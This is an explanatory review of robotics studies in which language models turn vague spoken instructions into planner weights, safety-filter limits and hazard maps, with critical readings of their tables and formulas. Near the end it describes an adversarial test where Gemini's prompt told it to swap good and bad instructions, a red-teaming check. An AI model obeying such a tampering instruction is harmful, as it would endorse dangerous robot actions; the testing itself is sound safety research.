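| Factory without humans | 2.55 (0.12) | 0.33 (0.05) | 13.8 (0.8) |
| Hospital | 1.41 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.06) | 23.6 (0.9) |
| At least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 1.74 (0.59) | 1.16 (0.20) | 19.8 (5.6) |

"Drive carefully" slowed the robot from a jogging pace to a walking pace, but also brought it 7 cm closer to people. That difference is larger than the spread in either condition and is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The distance must be the gap between the robot's body and the pedestrian's, because no run ended in a collision, and bodies with centres 15 cm apart would have collided.

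The smaller gap was probably unintended. The path-following cost has no term for distance to people, so unless GPT-4o-mini wrote one, it could make the robot more careful only by adjusting speed, smoothness and how closely the robot kept to the path. The gap resulted from those settings, and the hard limit prevents contact but requires no extra margin. The other rows fit this explanation. The robot that was told it was in a factory without humans stayed 33 cm away from the humans who were there, more than twice as far as the careful one. Slowness can't fully explain the smaller gap either, since the hospital instruction produced almost the same speed and a gap of 25 cm.

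Interpreting "carefully" as "slowly" is defensible. At 1.38 m/s, the robot's kinetic energy and its stopping distance with the same brakes are both 31 per cent of what they are at 2.49 m/s, which helps a lot if the speaker was worried about a collision. But if she was worried about the robot brushing past a frail patient, the robot did worse than it would have with no instruction. None of the first five conditions left the roughly 36 cm of clear space that Neggers and colleagues settled on for a much slower robot.

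Naming a distance worked much better, although the robot still came within 1.16 m on average when told to keep at least 1.5 m away. One likely reason is that the distance entered the cost function as a soft penalty. Another may be that the distance was measured between the centres of the robot and the person, as in the term GPT-4o-mini wrote for a similar request. If so, the width of the two bodies accounts for some of the missing 34 cm. The speaker presumably wants 1.5 m of empty space, but the instruction doesn't specify that.

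That term has two other problems as printed. It compares the squared distance with the safe distance, and it penalises the robot for being too far away instead of too close. Either the paper misprints the code, or the code had faults that the researchers missed when they checked it.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues conclude that the corridor results "match the high-level intention of the queries". But they wrote the queries themselves, and the simulation had no speaker with her own idea of what "carefully" meant. They also had a user give a real robot a string of instructions as it moved among four people. They report that the robot did as asked, but give no ratings from the user or the pedestrians. The conference version of *Hey Robot!* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) leaves tests with non-expert users to future work. So the corridor results show that the robot's behaviour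 changed, but not how far it was from what a speaker wanted.

### What the planner lets the model change

*Bootstrapped LLM Semantics for Context-Aware Path Planning* (Amani, Behesthi and Akhavian, 2025) used the same language model with a different planner, in which caution meant keeping more distance from objects. A simulated robot crosses a construction site. GPT-4o-mini rates the danger of each kind of object sixteen times, between 0 and 1, and a program combines the ratings into one figure for each kind. That figure scales a penalty that fades with distance from the object.

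When the prompt described the site as very busy, the figure for the forklift was 0.74, and the robot stayed at least 7.5 map units from every obstacle on a path 88 units long. When the prompt described the site as very empty, the figure was 0.38, and the robot came within 4.3 units of an obstacle on a path 71 units long. Speed did not change, because this planner only chooses a path.

GPT-4o-mini made one robot slower and another keep its distance. The instructions differed too, but much of the difference in behavior came from what the model could adjust in each planner. The engineers had largely decided what caution could mean before anyone gave an instruction. A stronger model would not remove this limit by itself, though in *Hey Robot!* it might be more likely to add the missing distance term.

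Planners also differ in how long an instruction lasts. In *Hey Robot!*, earlier instructions keep some influence as long as a newer one doesn't contradict them. In *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026), a language model sets weights, penalties and speed limits for a tracked robot, and these stay in force until new guidance arrives. If the guidance was to go gently over rubble, the robot will keep driving gently after the rubble ends, until the model receives another request.

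### Asking the passenger to confirm

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) extends the method to a simulated car and adds a check by the passenger. GPT-4o-mini again rates the terms of a cost function, which now has six. A program then divides each rating by the mean and multiplies it by a scale that an expert tuned by hand. Before the car changes its driving, the passenger reads a short description in everyday language and accepts it or objects.

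For "I'm feeling dizzy", the language model produced a description of gentler turns and no sudden acceleration or braking, which most passengers would accept. The weights also moved in the right direction. Acceleration was rated 7. Dividing that by the mean rating of 5.83 and multiplying by acceleration's hand-tuned scale of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.60. After a later request to drive normally, the weight was 0.47.

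The ride itself was no smoother for the dizzy passenger. As the car merged into traffic, its average acceleration was 0.25 m/s², compared with 0.22 m/s² for normal driving, and it turned the steering slightly faster. "Be conservative" lowered the average speed from 3.52 to 3.14 m/s, but its average acceleration was 0.28 m/s², the same as for "We are very late, please be quick". The differences may be noise, since the researchers give no measure of spread, but these figures don't support their claim that requests for comfort reduced acceleration and steering rates.

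Confirmation therefore lets the passenger catch a misunderstood request, but not weights that fail to produce the ride described. The passenger would have to notice the mismatch during the drive and complain, which the system allows. The experiments used scripted replies, so they don't show whether real passengers would spot a bad proposal.

A false description of the road led to a worse result, in which the car hit another vehicle. In the description the researchers gave the model, the car had already joined its lane safely and faced no immediate risk of collision. They then used the resulting weights from the start of the manoeuvre, before the car had merged. This planner puts a very heavy penalty on likely collisions, which the language model can't change, but the penalty is not a hard limit like the one in *Hey Robot!*.

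### Telling a real car that you are in a hurry

In *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested spoken commands with real drivers in a Lexus on test tracks. Their system, Talk2Drive, gave GPT-4 the driver's words along with the traffic and weather. GPT-4 returned settings such as a target speed and how far ahead the steering controller should look. A separate check blocked unsafe values, such as a target above the speed limit.

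The drivers made up their own commands, which the researchers sorted by directness. "Drive as fast as you can" is direct, "You are driving too conservatively" is a strong hint, and "I feel a bit motion-sick right now" is a mild one. The takeover rate is the share of trials in which the driver took control. Drivers did not know whether they were using Talk2Drive or a simpler system that reacted to keywords such as "accelerate".

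Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, applied the same idea with a smaller model that runs inside the car and also takes images of the road as input. The model sets the weights of a model predictive controller for steering and the settings of a simpler controller for speed. This time, they compared the system with the same car on its default settings.

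| Test | Direct | Less direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, highway, keywords | 33% | 63% | 77% |
| 2023, highway, GPT-4 | 7% | 20% | 31% |
| 2024, default settings | 19% | 12% | 36% |
| 2024, on-board model | 6% | 6% | 8% |

Both comparisons are easy to beat, because a keyword system can do little with "I'm really in a hurry now" and default settings don't respond to the driver at all. The takeover rate is more informative. When drivers only hinted at what they wanted on the highway, they took over from GPT-4 in 31 per cent of trials, though delays may explain some of those takeovers.

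The 2024 percentages probably come from a small number of trips. They fit 105 trips with each system, the total for seven drivers using five instructions in each of three driving scenarios. If so, takeovers fell from 24 with the default settings to 7 with the on-board model. For indirect instructions, they would have fallen from 13 to 3.

Cui and colleagues also scored the 2024 settings without drivers. Experts labelled each command as aggressive, moderate or conservative, and the score measured how well the car's settings fitted a range for that style. The on-board model scored between 90 and 96 out of 100, depending on the scenario. The default settings, which ignored the command, scored between 88 and 92. Because the default settings scored nearly as high, the score is weak evidence of how well a system understands commands. Takeovers distinguish the model from the default settings far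 better.

Researchers do some of the interpreting in these systems. Talk2Drive's prompt includes a worked example in which a driver complains that the car drives "too aggressively", and this is interpreted as too fast. A driver might equally mean that the car brakes late or follows too closely. In the rerun by Feakins and colleagues, all four language models responded to that complaint by adjusting the speed, as would be expected if their prompts included the example.

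Both versions of the system also learn from the driver. After a trip she can give feedback such as "a little bit too fast", and the system stores it with her command and the settings it used. In the 2024 study, three drivers took over from the car in 44 per cent of trips with the default settings, 24 per cent with the language model alone and 7 per cent with the model and its memory. For these three drivers, adding the memory lowered the takeover rate nearly as much as adding the language model had. The car doesn't ask beforehand what a driver means by "hurry", so she can correct it only after a trip that didn't suit her.

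Newer general-purpose models can respond differently to the same vague remark. When Feakins and colleagues tested "The front vehicle is weird", GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed, while Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo moved to the right lane. All four responded to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane, as the software's own keyword rule does. The models matched that rule on 57 to 70 per cent of commands, but the rule is only a point of comparison, and a response that departs from it may be closer to what the driver meant.

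GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds on average from speech to command. At 50 km/h a car covers 43 m in that time, so a driver who asks the car to slow down for a bend may already be in the bend when it slows.

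## "Be extra careful near the stairs": an instruction becomes a forbidden region

In *Hey Robot!*, an instruction could change the weights in the planner's cost function, but not the hard limit that stopped the robot from hitting pedestrians. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) lets an instruction create new hard limits. A language model turns a sentence such as "Be extra careful near stairs" into a failure set, which is the set of states the robot must avoid, and a safety filter overrides the planner when the robot is about to enter that set.

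### A form with five fields

The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, fills in a short form based on the sentence, a description of what the robot can do, and a few worked examples. The right-hand column below shows an invented example.

| Field | Meaning | Entry for "Be extra careful near stairs" |
|---|---|---|
| type | Kind of rule | Intent |
| obj | Object the rule is about | Stairs |
| buffer | Distance to keep | 0.5 m |
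| vel_max | Highest speed | 0.3 m/s |
| angular_vel_max | Highest turning speed | 0.5 rad/s |

Rules come in three kinds. "Avoid the swimming pool" forbids a place and "slow down on the carpet" limits speed. "Be quiet around the bed" only expresses an intention, which GPT-4o has to turn into a limit on distance, speed or both.

Some speakers supply a number, as in "keep 0.25 m away from cars". "Be extra careful near stairs" gives no number, so every number on the form comes from GPT-4o. If an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another, GPT-4o is prompted to ask the speaker about it. Each completed form joins a list of active rules, and the robot must obey all of them at once.

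### Finding the stairs

The robot then has to locate the stairs. It runs two image models on each camera picture. The first can match almost any word to a rough area of the picture. The second draws accurate outlines around objects but does not link them to the speaker's words. A program keeps the outlines that overlap enough with the area the first model found.

A depth camera measures the distance to each point in the outline, which lets the robot locate the stairs in three dimensions. The robot combines the points from successive pictures and flattens them onto a map of the floor. Flattening is useful for instructions such as "do not go beneath tables" because it marks all the floor under the tabletop, most of which the robot's ordinary obstacle map would leave open.

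The program can now calculate the distance from any position to the stairs.

### What the formula does with "careful"

Each rule gives every state a score, and a state is in the failure set if its score minus the buffer is zero or less. Feng and colleagues print these formulas for the three kinds of rule:

place: score = distance to the object

speed: score = min(speed limit − speed, turning limit − turning speed)

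intent: score = max(distance to the object, min(speed limit − speed, turning limit − turning speed))

Taking the smaller of two numbers means both conditions must hold, and taking the larger means one is enough. The intent formula therefore seems to let the robot move fast if it is far from the stairs, or be close to them if it moves slowly, which is a sensible reading of "careful".

Now suppose that the robot is driving straight ahead at 0.2 m/s, 0.4 m from the stairs, with the limits in the form above. Its score minus the buffer is:

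max(0.4, min(0.3 − 0.2, 0.5 − 0)) − 0.5 = 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1

The robot is in the failure set even though it is moving slower than the limit. Stopping doesn't help, because a stationary robot's result is max(0.4, 0.3) − 0.5, which is also −0.1.

This happens because the formula subtracts the buffer, a distance in metres, from whichever number is larger, even when that number is a speed margin. To count as slow enough, the robot would have to be more than 0.5 m/s below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is 0.3 m/s. With these entries, the speed limit has no effect, and "be extra careful near the stairs" means "stay more than half a metre from the stairs". If the formula subtracted the buffer from the distance alone, the same slow robot would get max(−0.1, 0.1) = 0.1 and could carry on.

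The subtraction is unlikely to be a one-line misprint, because the formula that combines all the active rules also subtracts the buffer. But the software may differ from both formulas. The printed speed formula doesn't mention the object, so "move slowly near the sofa" would slow the robot everywhere in the house. The software presumably contains a condition that the equations leave out.

### The best worst case

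A robot can be outside the failure set and still be unable to avoid it, so the filter also has to look ahead. It considers different sequences of acceleration and steering over a short stretch of time. For each sequence it finds the lowest margin that the robot would have at any step, and the safety score is the highest of these lows:

safety score = max over control sequences of (min over time steps of the margin)

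For example, the simulated robot has a top speed of 1.5 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s², so it needs 0.375 m to stop from top speed. If we ignore steering, its safety score is the distance left between it and the forbidden region after it brakes at once. When it is driving at top speed straight toward a region 0.6 m away, the score is 0.225. At 0.3 m, the score is −0.075, and the robot cannot avoid entering the region.

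The program can't try every possible future. It samples 50 sequences, keeps the best and samples 50 more around that one.

Feng and colleagues built two versions of the filter. The "least-restrictive" version lets the planner's command through if the safety score stays above 0.25, and otherwise carries out the first step of the safest sequence. They chose 0.25 because the robot's radius is 0.25 m. In the example, the filter would therefore take over 0.625 m from the region. But the threshold also applies to speed rules, whose scores are in metres per second. If it is applied as printed, a speed limit of 0.3 m/s with no buffer would leave the planner in control only below 0.05 m/s.

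The "smooth-blending" version starts with 25 standard actions, discards those that would lower the safety score too quickly, and picks the remaining action closest to the planner's command. Feng and colleagues found that this version worked better for speed rules. The printed setting would let a score of 0.1 fall to −0.4 in one step, so the software probably scales the setting by the length of the step.

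Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither version formally guarantees that the robot will stay safe, because the filter looks only a short way ahead and samples at random. They argue that this matters little for a robot that can stop within a few steps.

### Keeping the rule and finishing the errand

They tested the system in simulated homes and gardens with perfect sensors, running each instruction five times.

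| Example of the instructions | Runs | Kept the rule | Kept it and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid going beneath the table | 25 | 100% | 92% |
| Maintain 0.25 m margin from cars | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Move slowly on the carpet | 30 | 93% | 90% |
| Avoid table + move slowly on carpet | 15 | 93% | 73% |
| Be extra careful near stairs | 10 | 100% | 60% |

The last row covers the stairs and one other instruction of the same type, "Fruits can fall from the trees". The robot followed the rule in all ten runs but reached its goal in only six. It ran out of time in the other four, twice because the image models had made the forbidden region too large and twice because the filter kept overriding the planner. A robot that never moved would also have followed the rule every time, so the 100 per cent compliance rate means little without the 60 per cent success rate. Ten runs are too few to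 estimate the success rate precisely, and the result is compatible with a true rate of 35 or 80 per cent.

Feng and colleagues also checked the forms by giving GPT-4o each of 12 instructions five times. It filled in the form correctly in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. They do not say who judged the forms or by what standard.

Anybody can see whether the form for "Maintain 0.25 m margin from cars" is right, because the instruction gives the distance. For "Be extra careful near stairs", a judge can confirm that the object is the stairs, but buffers of 0.3 m and 1 m would both look reasonable. Nobody in the experiment said how far from the stairs they wanted the robot to stay, so the 52 correct forms do not show that GPT-4o's numbers matched what any speaker wanted. The 100 per cent figure has the same problem, since a robot can follow a rule perfectly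 when the number in the rule is wrong.

Some instructions in an older benchmark were written from a known distance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) gave crowd workers a minimum safe distance and asked them to write an instruction that expressed it. One wrote, "Three feet is the minimum distance to all the dark blue circles." People given a number to communicate tend to state it, so these sentences test how well a program reads limits, not how well it guesses them. A test of "careful" would have to take the instruction from a speaker first and then ask her to mark the distance on the floor.

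### A region four times too large

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already presented a filter that updates the failure set when somebody speaks. The paper measures the difference between the failure set "in the human's mind" and the one the robot infers.

Their robot uses an object detector to draw a box around whatever the speaker named, and projects the box onto the floor. It then applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes every state from which the robot can no longer avoid the failure set. The robot 0.2 m from the staircase and rolling too fast to stop was in such a state while it was still on the floor. The calculation also allows for disturbances, such as wheels slipping, up to a fixed size. If the model of the robot's motion is right and the disturbances stay within that size, the filter can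 guarantee that the robot stays out of the failure set.

The guarantee holds only if the robot receives the instruction in time. In a simulated home gym, the calculation took 3 seconds after each change to the failure set. When the instruction came 12 seconds into the drive, the robot was already too close to avoid the area completely, and the filter could only get it out as fast as possible.

Santos and colleagues also tested a robot without the filter, representing the forbidden region as a high penalty in its planner's cost function. That robot collided with something in the gym and, in a hallway, drove over the rug it was supposed to avoid. With the filter, the robot followed the rule in both places, although the filter was in control 62 per cent of the time in the hallway. These were single demonstrations with a fixed start and goal, so they don't show that penalties always fail.

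Robots also take longer to reach their goal when they obey such instructions. A real robot that had to avoid an area surrounded by caution tape took 26 seconds instead of 18.

Santos and colleagues tested how much wording mattered by describing one corner of the gym in four ways. When they told the robot to avoid the "floormat and weights", the forbidden region was 0.83 times the size of the correct one. For "exercise station" it was 4.04 times the size and covered most of the room. They attributed this to the vaguer wording. But the simulator supplied the same correct region for all four phrases, one of which was "workout room", and a robot that closed off the whole room in response to that phrase would have been following the instruction literally.

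The boxes are also crude. When Feng and colleagues combined Santos and colleagues' detector with their own filter, the robot ran out of time in 45 per cent of runs with instructions to avoid a place, because the forbidden region was too large. With Feng and colleagues' more accurate outlines, it ran out of time in 5 per cent.

### Turning the instruction into logic

LIMP, a system that Quartey, Rosen and colleagues present in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (2024), gives the user something to check before the robot moves. It translates the instruction into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at different times. "Go to the kitchen, and keep away from the stairs on the way" could become:

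(not near(stairs)) until near(kitchen)

GPT-4 writes the formula. A program converts it into a chart of the steps that would satisfy it, and the planner looks for a route through the chart. Any plan it finds is correct by construction, meaning the method can only produce plans that satisfy the formula. Another program uses fixed rules to translate the chart back into English, and if the user objects, GPT-4 writes another formula.

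Quartey and colleagues tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments, without corrections from users. On the 39 instructions that combined descriptions of where things were with an order of steps, 79 per cent of LIMP's plans met every requirement, compared with 38 per cent for each of two systems that did not use logic. On instructions that left something out, LIMP succeeded on 76 per cent and one of the other systems on 96 per cent. In one of these instructions, the speaker mentions liking fruit and asks the robot to put something suitable on the yellow sofa. The other system could suggest a fruit, but LIMP's logic required the object to be specified.

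The formula also doesn't define "near". LIMP counts the robot as near an object when the distance between them falls below a threshold, which an engineer can set for all objects or GPT-4 can guess from the instruction. The description that the user checks covers the objects and the order of the steps, so she can catch a robot that has confused the kitchen with the bathroom, but she won't learn that "near the stairs" means within 50 cm.

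LIMP's planner is also limited to instructions that the robot can finish. The example above ends when the robot reaches the kitchen, but "never go near the stairs" has no end. LIMP can write a formula for that instruction but can't plan with it.

### One filter for many rules

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses a trained neural network instead of a form or formula when the robot is running. The network takes in camera images, the position of a robot arm, a written rule such as "avoid the wine bottle" and a proposed movement, and estimates the worst margin that will follow, much like the safety score in Feng and colleagues' system. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples other movements and, from those the network rates as safe, picks the one closest to the original. A separate filter is useful partly because robots trained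 end to end can ignore such a rule when it is part of their instructions.

The word "avoid" still depends on a number. To train the network, Tabbara and colleagues scored each state by the distance between the arm and the named object, minus a margin of 0.02, or 2 cm. Anything closer than that counted as a collision. In Feng and colleagues' system, a speaker who wants a 10 cm margin can have someone change one entry on the form. In Tabbara and colleagues' system, the margin is part of the training, which takes three to five days and included no phrase that means 10 cm.

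In a simulated task in which the arm had to move a block past obstacles, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76 to 46 per cent, but the share in which the arm finished the task fell from 100 to 40 per cent. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84 to 72 per cent, while the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62 to 6 per cent. The filter did respond to the wording of the rule. When Tabbara and colleagues steered the arm toward an object in the first task, the arm touched the object in 26 per cent of runs if the rule named it and in 74 per cent if the rule did not. For objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 52 and 60 per cent, so naming the object made little difference.

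In another test, the rule was to grasp a cube of a certain colour, but the only object of that colour was a cylinder. The filter guided the arm to the correct cylinder in 64 per cent of runs. Tabbara and colleagues point out that whether it should do this or refuse depends on what the user intended. The guess would help a user who said "cube" by mistake, but not one who wanted a cube and had looked at the wrong table.

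Distance is a poor measure of some failures, such as spilling a drink or knocking over a stack. Tabbara and colleagues therefore tested whether vision-language models could judge failure from images. They showed eleven models 500 moments from simulated tasks. In half of these moments, the arm was violating a rule to avoid one or two objects.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Failures caught | Safe moments recognised |
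|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 75.8% | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4% | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0% | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 60.6% | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 53.6% | 9.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.4% | 30.0% | 74.8% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 50.8% | 1.6% | 100% |
| Cosmos v2-8b | 50.6% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
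| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |

A model that always answered "no failure" would score 50 per cent, and the last four did almost exactly that. Even Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robots, missed 44 per cent of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught the most, but it raised a false alarm at nearly two thirds of the safe moments, so a filter that relied on it would keep interrupting the arm for no reason.

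The models that Farooq and colleagues tested may have disagreed with the labels about what "extreme proximity" meant, but these models had little to interpret, because the prompt defined a failure as any touching, moving, tilting or spilling of the named object. Many of the errors probably came from misreading the scene. GPT-5.5 correctly identified the object closest to the gripper 52 per cent of the time, and Gemini 73 per cent. The two camera views may also have hidden some contacts.

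### What a guarantee covers

Let F be the set of states that the speaker wants the robot to avoid, and G the set that the robot has inferred. A filter can guarantee at most that the robot stays out of G. This guarantees that it stays out of F only if G contains all of F, which no calculation about brakes or wheel slip can establish.

Santos and colleagues' figures show how this can fail. If G has 0.83 times the area of F, at least 17 per cent of F must lie outside G, and the robot could drive over that part of the mat even with the filter working as designed. In practice this did little harm, because the missing parts were mostly far from the robot, which ignored distant points. Even a G with four times the area of F might not cover it, since G could be in the wrong place.

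When an instruction is vague, F may have no definite edge for G to contain. An engineer could make G large enough to include every borderline case, but the robot would then finish fewer errands.

People who build such systems know this limit well. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, distinguishes whether the robot understood the user from whether its actions had the intended effects and whether its map still matches the world. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) makes a related criticism, that researchers in the field have seldom formally defined "correct" behavior.

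The usual reply is that people can at least inspect and correct a written specification. If the robot keeps too far from the stairs, someone can change the 0.5 in the form to 0.3. Tabbara and colleagues' filter has no such entry to edit, because the network combines the rule with the images in a list of 2,048 numbers. After an accident, a form or formula would also help show whether the language model had misread the instruction or the filter had failed to enforce it.

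How much this helps depends on whether people can spot a bad specification. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, most of whom had little experience with formal logic. Each participant judged whether 30 specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a grid would always lead to a win. They chose the right answer from three options 45 per cent of the time. They tended to approve specifications that allowed the robots to lose, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Writing the rules in English instead of symbols made no significant difference.

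Those specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, and a form with five fields is much easier to read. But a reader also has to know what the robot will do with the entries. If the form for the stairs said "buffer 0.5 m, maximum speed 0.3 m/s", the printed formula would forbid the robot from being 0.4 m away from them at all, but a reader would probably expect it to pass slowly at that distance. A map of the landing with the forbidden region marked on it would make the restriction easier to see.

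## "Dangerous" judged from a camera image: hazard maps made by AI models

Unlike "Be extra careful near the stairs," the instruction "Don't go anywhere dangerous" doesn't name a hazard, so something has to decide what the robot should keep away from. Several research systems use a vision-language model to decide this. A vision-language model is an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text.

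An earlier system, VoxPoser (2023), used such models to make a three-dimensional map of values around a robot arm, showing where it should go and what it should avoid. *IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025) points out that VoxPoser's user still had to name the things to avoid, as in "watch out for that vase!" The newer systems don't require the user to name them.

### From a photograph to a cost map

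In *Language as Cost* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a simulated four-legged robot walks to a destination while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini check for hazards on the way.

1. GPT-4o receives the robot's camera image and a request to identify possible dangers. It describes the scene, lists the objects, reasons about what could go wrong and returns a list of hazards. It listed a closed door because the door might open abruptly, and an occupied chair because the person might suddenly stand up.
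2. GPT-4o-mini gives each hazard an "anxiety score" of 1, 2 or 3.
3. As in Feng and colleagues' system, an image model and a depth camera locate each hazard on a map of the floor, where a program marks it with its score.
4. The program spreads each score over the surrounding floor, and the planner looks for a route with a low cost.

The language models take about four seconds per inference, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 4 m. Meanwhile, the image model keeps searching for hazards on the latest list, but it can't detect a kind of hazard that isn't on the list yet.

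The program spreads the scores with these formulas:

cost = (score / 3) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

σ = σ₀ × log(score / T)

Here d is the distance from the hazard and σ sets how far the cost spreads. Where costs overlap, the highest one applies. Walls and other obstacles have a cost of 1, which means impassable. A hazard with the top score of 3 also has a cost of 1 at its centre, so the model can make that point impassable too.

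Oh and colleagues chose the three-point scale, the shape of the curve, σ₀ and T, but the paper doesn't give the values of σ₀ and T. The table shows how much T matters, assuming σ₀ is 0.5 m.

| Anxiety score | σ with T = 0.5 | Cost 1 m away | σ with T = 0.1 | Cost 1 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 m | 0.01 | 1.15 m | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.69 m | 0.24 | 1.50 m | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.90 m | 0.54 | 1.70 m | 0.84 |

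At a distance of 1 m, a score of 2 with the first setting gives about the same cost as a score of 1 with the second. The researchers' choice of T can therefore affect the cost as much as a full point on the model's scale. Somebody also has to decide how many metres of detour the robot should accept to avoid a cost of 0.5.

Oh and colleagues tested the system ten times in each of three simulated situations: a danger sign appeared that was not on the original map, a door opened as the robot approached, and a seated person stood up and pushed the chair back. The robot reached its goal without a collision in all 30 runs. A robot that mapped only visible obstacles avoided the sign every time but failed all 20 runs with the door and the chair. A third system, which raises the penalty on a place only after something has gone wrong there, succeeded in 27 runs.

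These tests don't show how well GPT-4o distinguishes dangerous things from harmless ones. A robot that stayed away from every door and chair would also have had a perfect result. The researchers didn't count missed hazards or harmless things the robot avoided, though they acknowledge that trips may take slightly longer when there is no hazard.

They also made maps from real recordings of a hallway and snowy ground. The maps had higher hazard values around a closed door, an occupied chair, a lift and a patch of snow. These all seem reasonable, but only the researchers judged them. A resident might know that the door belongs to a locked cupboard, but the system has no way for her to tell it.

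### Which objects a robot arm may push

A robot arm reaching for a jar at the back of a crowded shelf may have to touch something on the way. In IMPACT, GPT-4o scores each object in a picture of the scene from 0 to 10, where a higher score means that contact with the object is less acceptable. In one scene, it gave a toy bear 3 and a wine glass 8.

Ling and colleagues set the cut-off so that the arm may push objects with a cost of 5 or lower but has to avoid those with a cost of 6 or higher. The planner also accounts for the direction of each push, since pushing the bear into the wine glass could break the glass.

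In 20 simulated scenes, the arm succeeded in 73.75 per cent of trials, compared with 15.75 per cent when the same planner tried to avoid all contact. Most of this improvement came from allowing contact at all. When the researchers set the penalty for touching each object to 0, so that the arm could touch anything, it still succeeded in 65 per cent of trials. GPT-4o's judgments therefore added about 9 percentage points with this planner, and about 13 and 8 with two others.

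The definition of success partly relied on the same judgments, because the penalties GPT-4o had given to the objects the arm hit had to total less than 10. For the one independent check, a human annotator picked one or two unsafe objects in each scene, and the arm could not move any of them by 10 cm or more, so a run in which it pushed a wine glass 9 cm could still pass.

Ling and colleagues also asked 25 people to watch pairs of videos and choose the more acceptable movement. For one of the planners, people preferred the version with GPT-4o's costs in 11 of 20 scenes and the version that tried to avoid all contact in 6, with no preference in the other 3. But they judged whole movements, so they may have preferred a more direct path without agreeing with the costs GPT-4o assigned.

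On a real robot arm, the success rate was 61 per cent. The researchers list costs "misaligned with human preferences" among the main causes of failure, but don't say how often GPT-4o rated a fragile object too low or a sturdy one too high.

### Water above a laptop

Some things are dangerous only in combination, such as a cup of water and a laptop. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to find such combinations and a safety filter to keep a robot arm from creating them.

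Here, GPT-4o works from a list of objects instead of the picture. For each object, it judges whether the item in the robot's hand would be unsafe in any of 12 positions relative to that object, such as above, under or around it. It also decides whether the arm should move cautiously near the object and whether the held item must stay level. The filter then adjusts any command that would break one of these rules.

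GPT-4o's answers contain no numbers, so the researchers had to supply them. They made "above the laptop" extend higher than the arm can reach, so the arm can't carry water over the laptop at any height. In their demonstration of caution, the filter let the arm approach the edge of a forbidden region at no more than a quarter of the usual speed limit for the same distance.

To check GPT-4o's judgments, Brunke and colleagues made a list of more than 50 correct rules. GPT-4o found 99 per cent of them, but only 60 per cent of the rules it produced were correct. If the list had exactly 50 rules, GPT-4o would have produced about 82 rules, including 33 that were unnecessary by the researchers' standard. This may be a good balance if a ruined laptop is much worse than a detour, but each unnecessary rule makes some tasks slower or impossible.

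The figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until GPT-4o did well enough on this same list. Still, this is the only one of the three systems for which researchers measured both missed hazards and unnecessary precautions.

With the filter on, the arm broke no rules in 40 test movements. Without it, an arm carrying a cup of water near some books was breaking a rule 70 per cent of the time. But perfect compliance doesn't show that GPT-4o's rules were right, just as it didn't in Feng and colleagues' tests.

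### The ASIMOV benchmark and written constitutions

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compares models' judgments with people's on a larger scale. In its benchmark, ASIMOV, models judge whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation.

Some of the situations began as photographs of homes and offices. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, suggested a way to make each scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote good, bad and neutral instructions for the new scene. Other situations came from hospital injury reports or science fiction.

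Gemini also wrote rules to prevent the bad outcomes, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The researchers combined these rules into "constitutions", lists of rules placed at the start of a model's prompt. To refine a rule, a model generated a case in which the rule gave the wrong result, then amended the rule to cover that case.

The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the 1,140 human labels in the benchmark's evaluation set. In the "adversary" test, the prompt told Gemini to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution, to see whether it would still follow the rules if someone had tampered with it.

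| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline result is its best average, 84.3 per cent, which depends heavily on the adversary test. In normal use, the 128 rules raised agreement by only about 4 points over no constitution, and the two-line constitution did slightly better. Most people would not read the 128 rules, which run to about 300,000 characters, before giving a robot an order.

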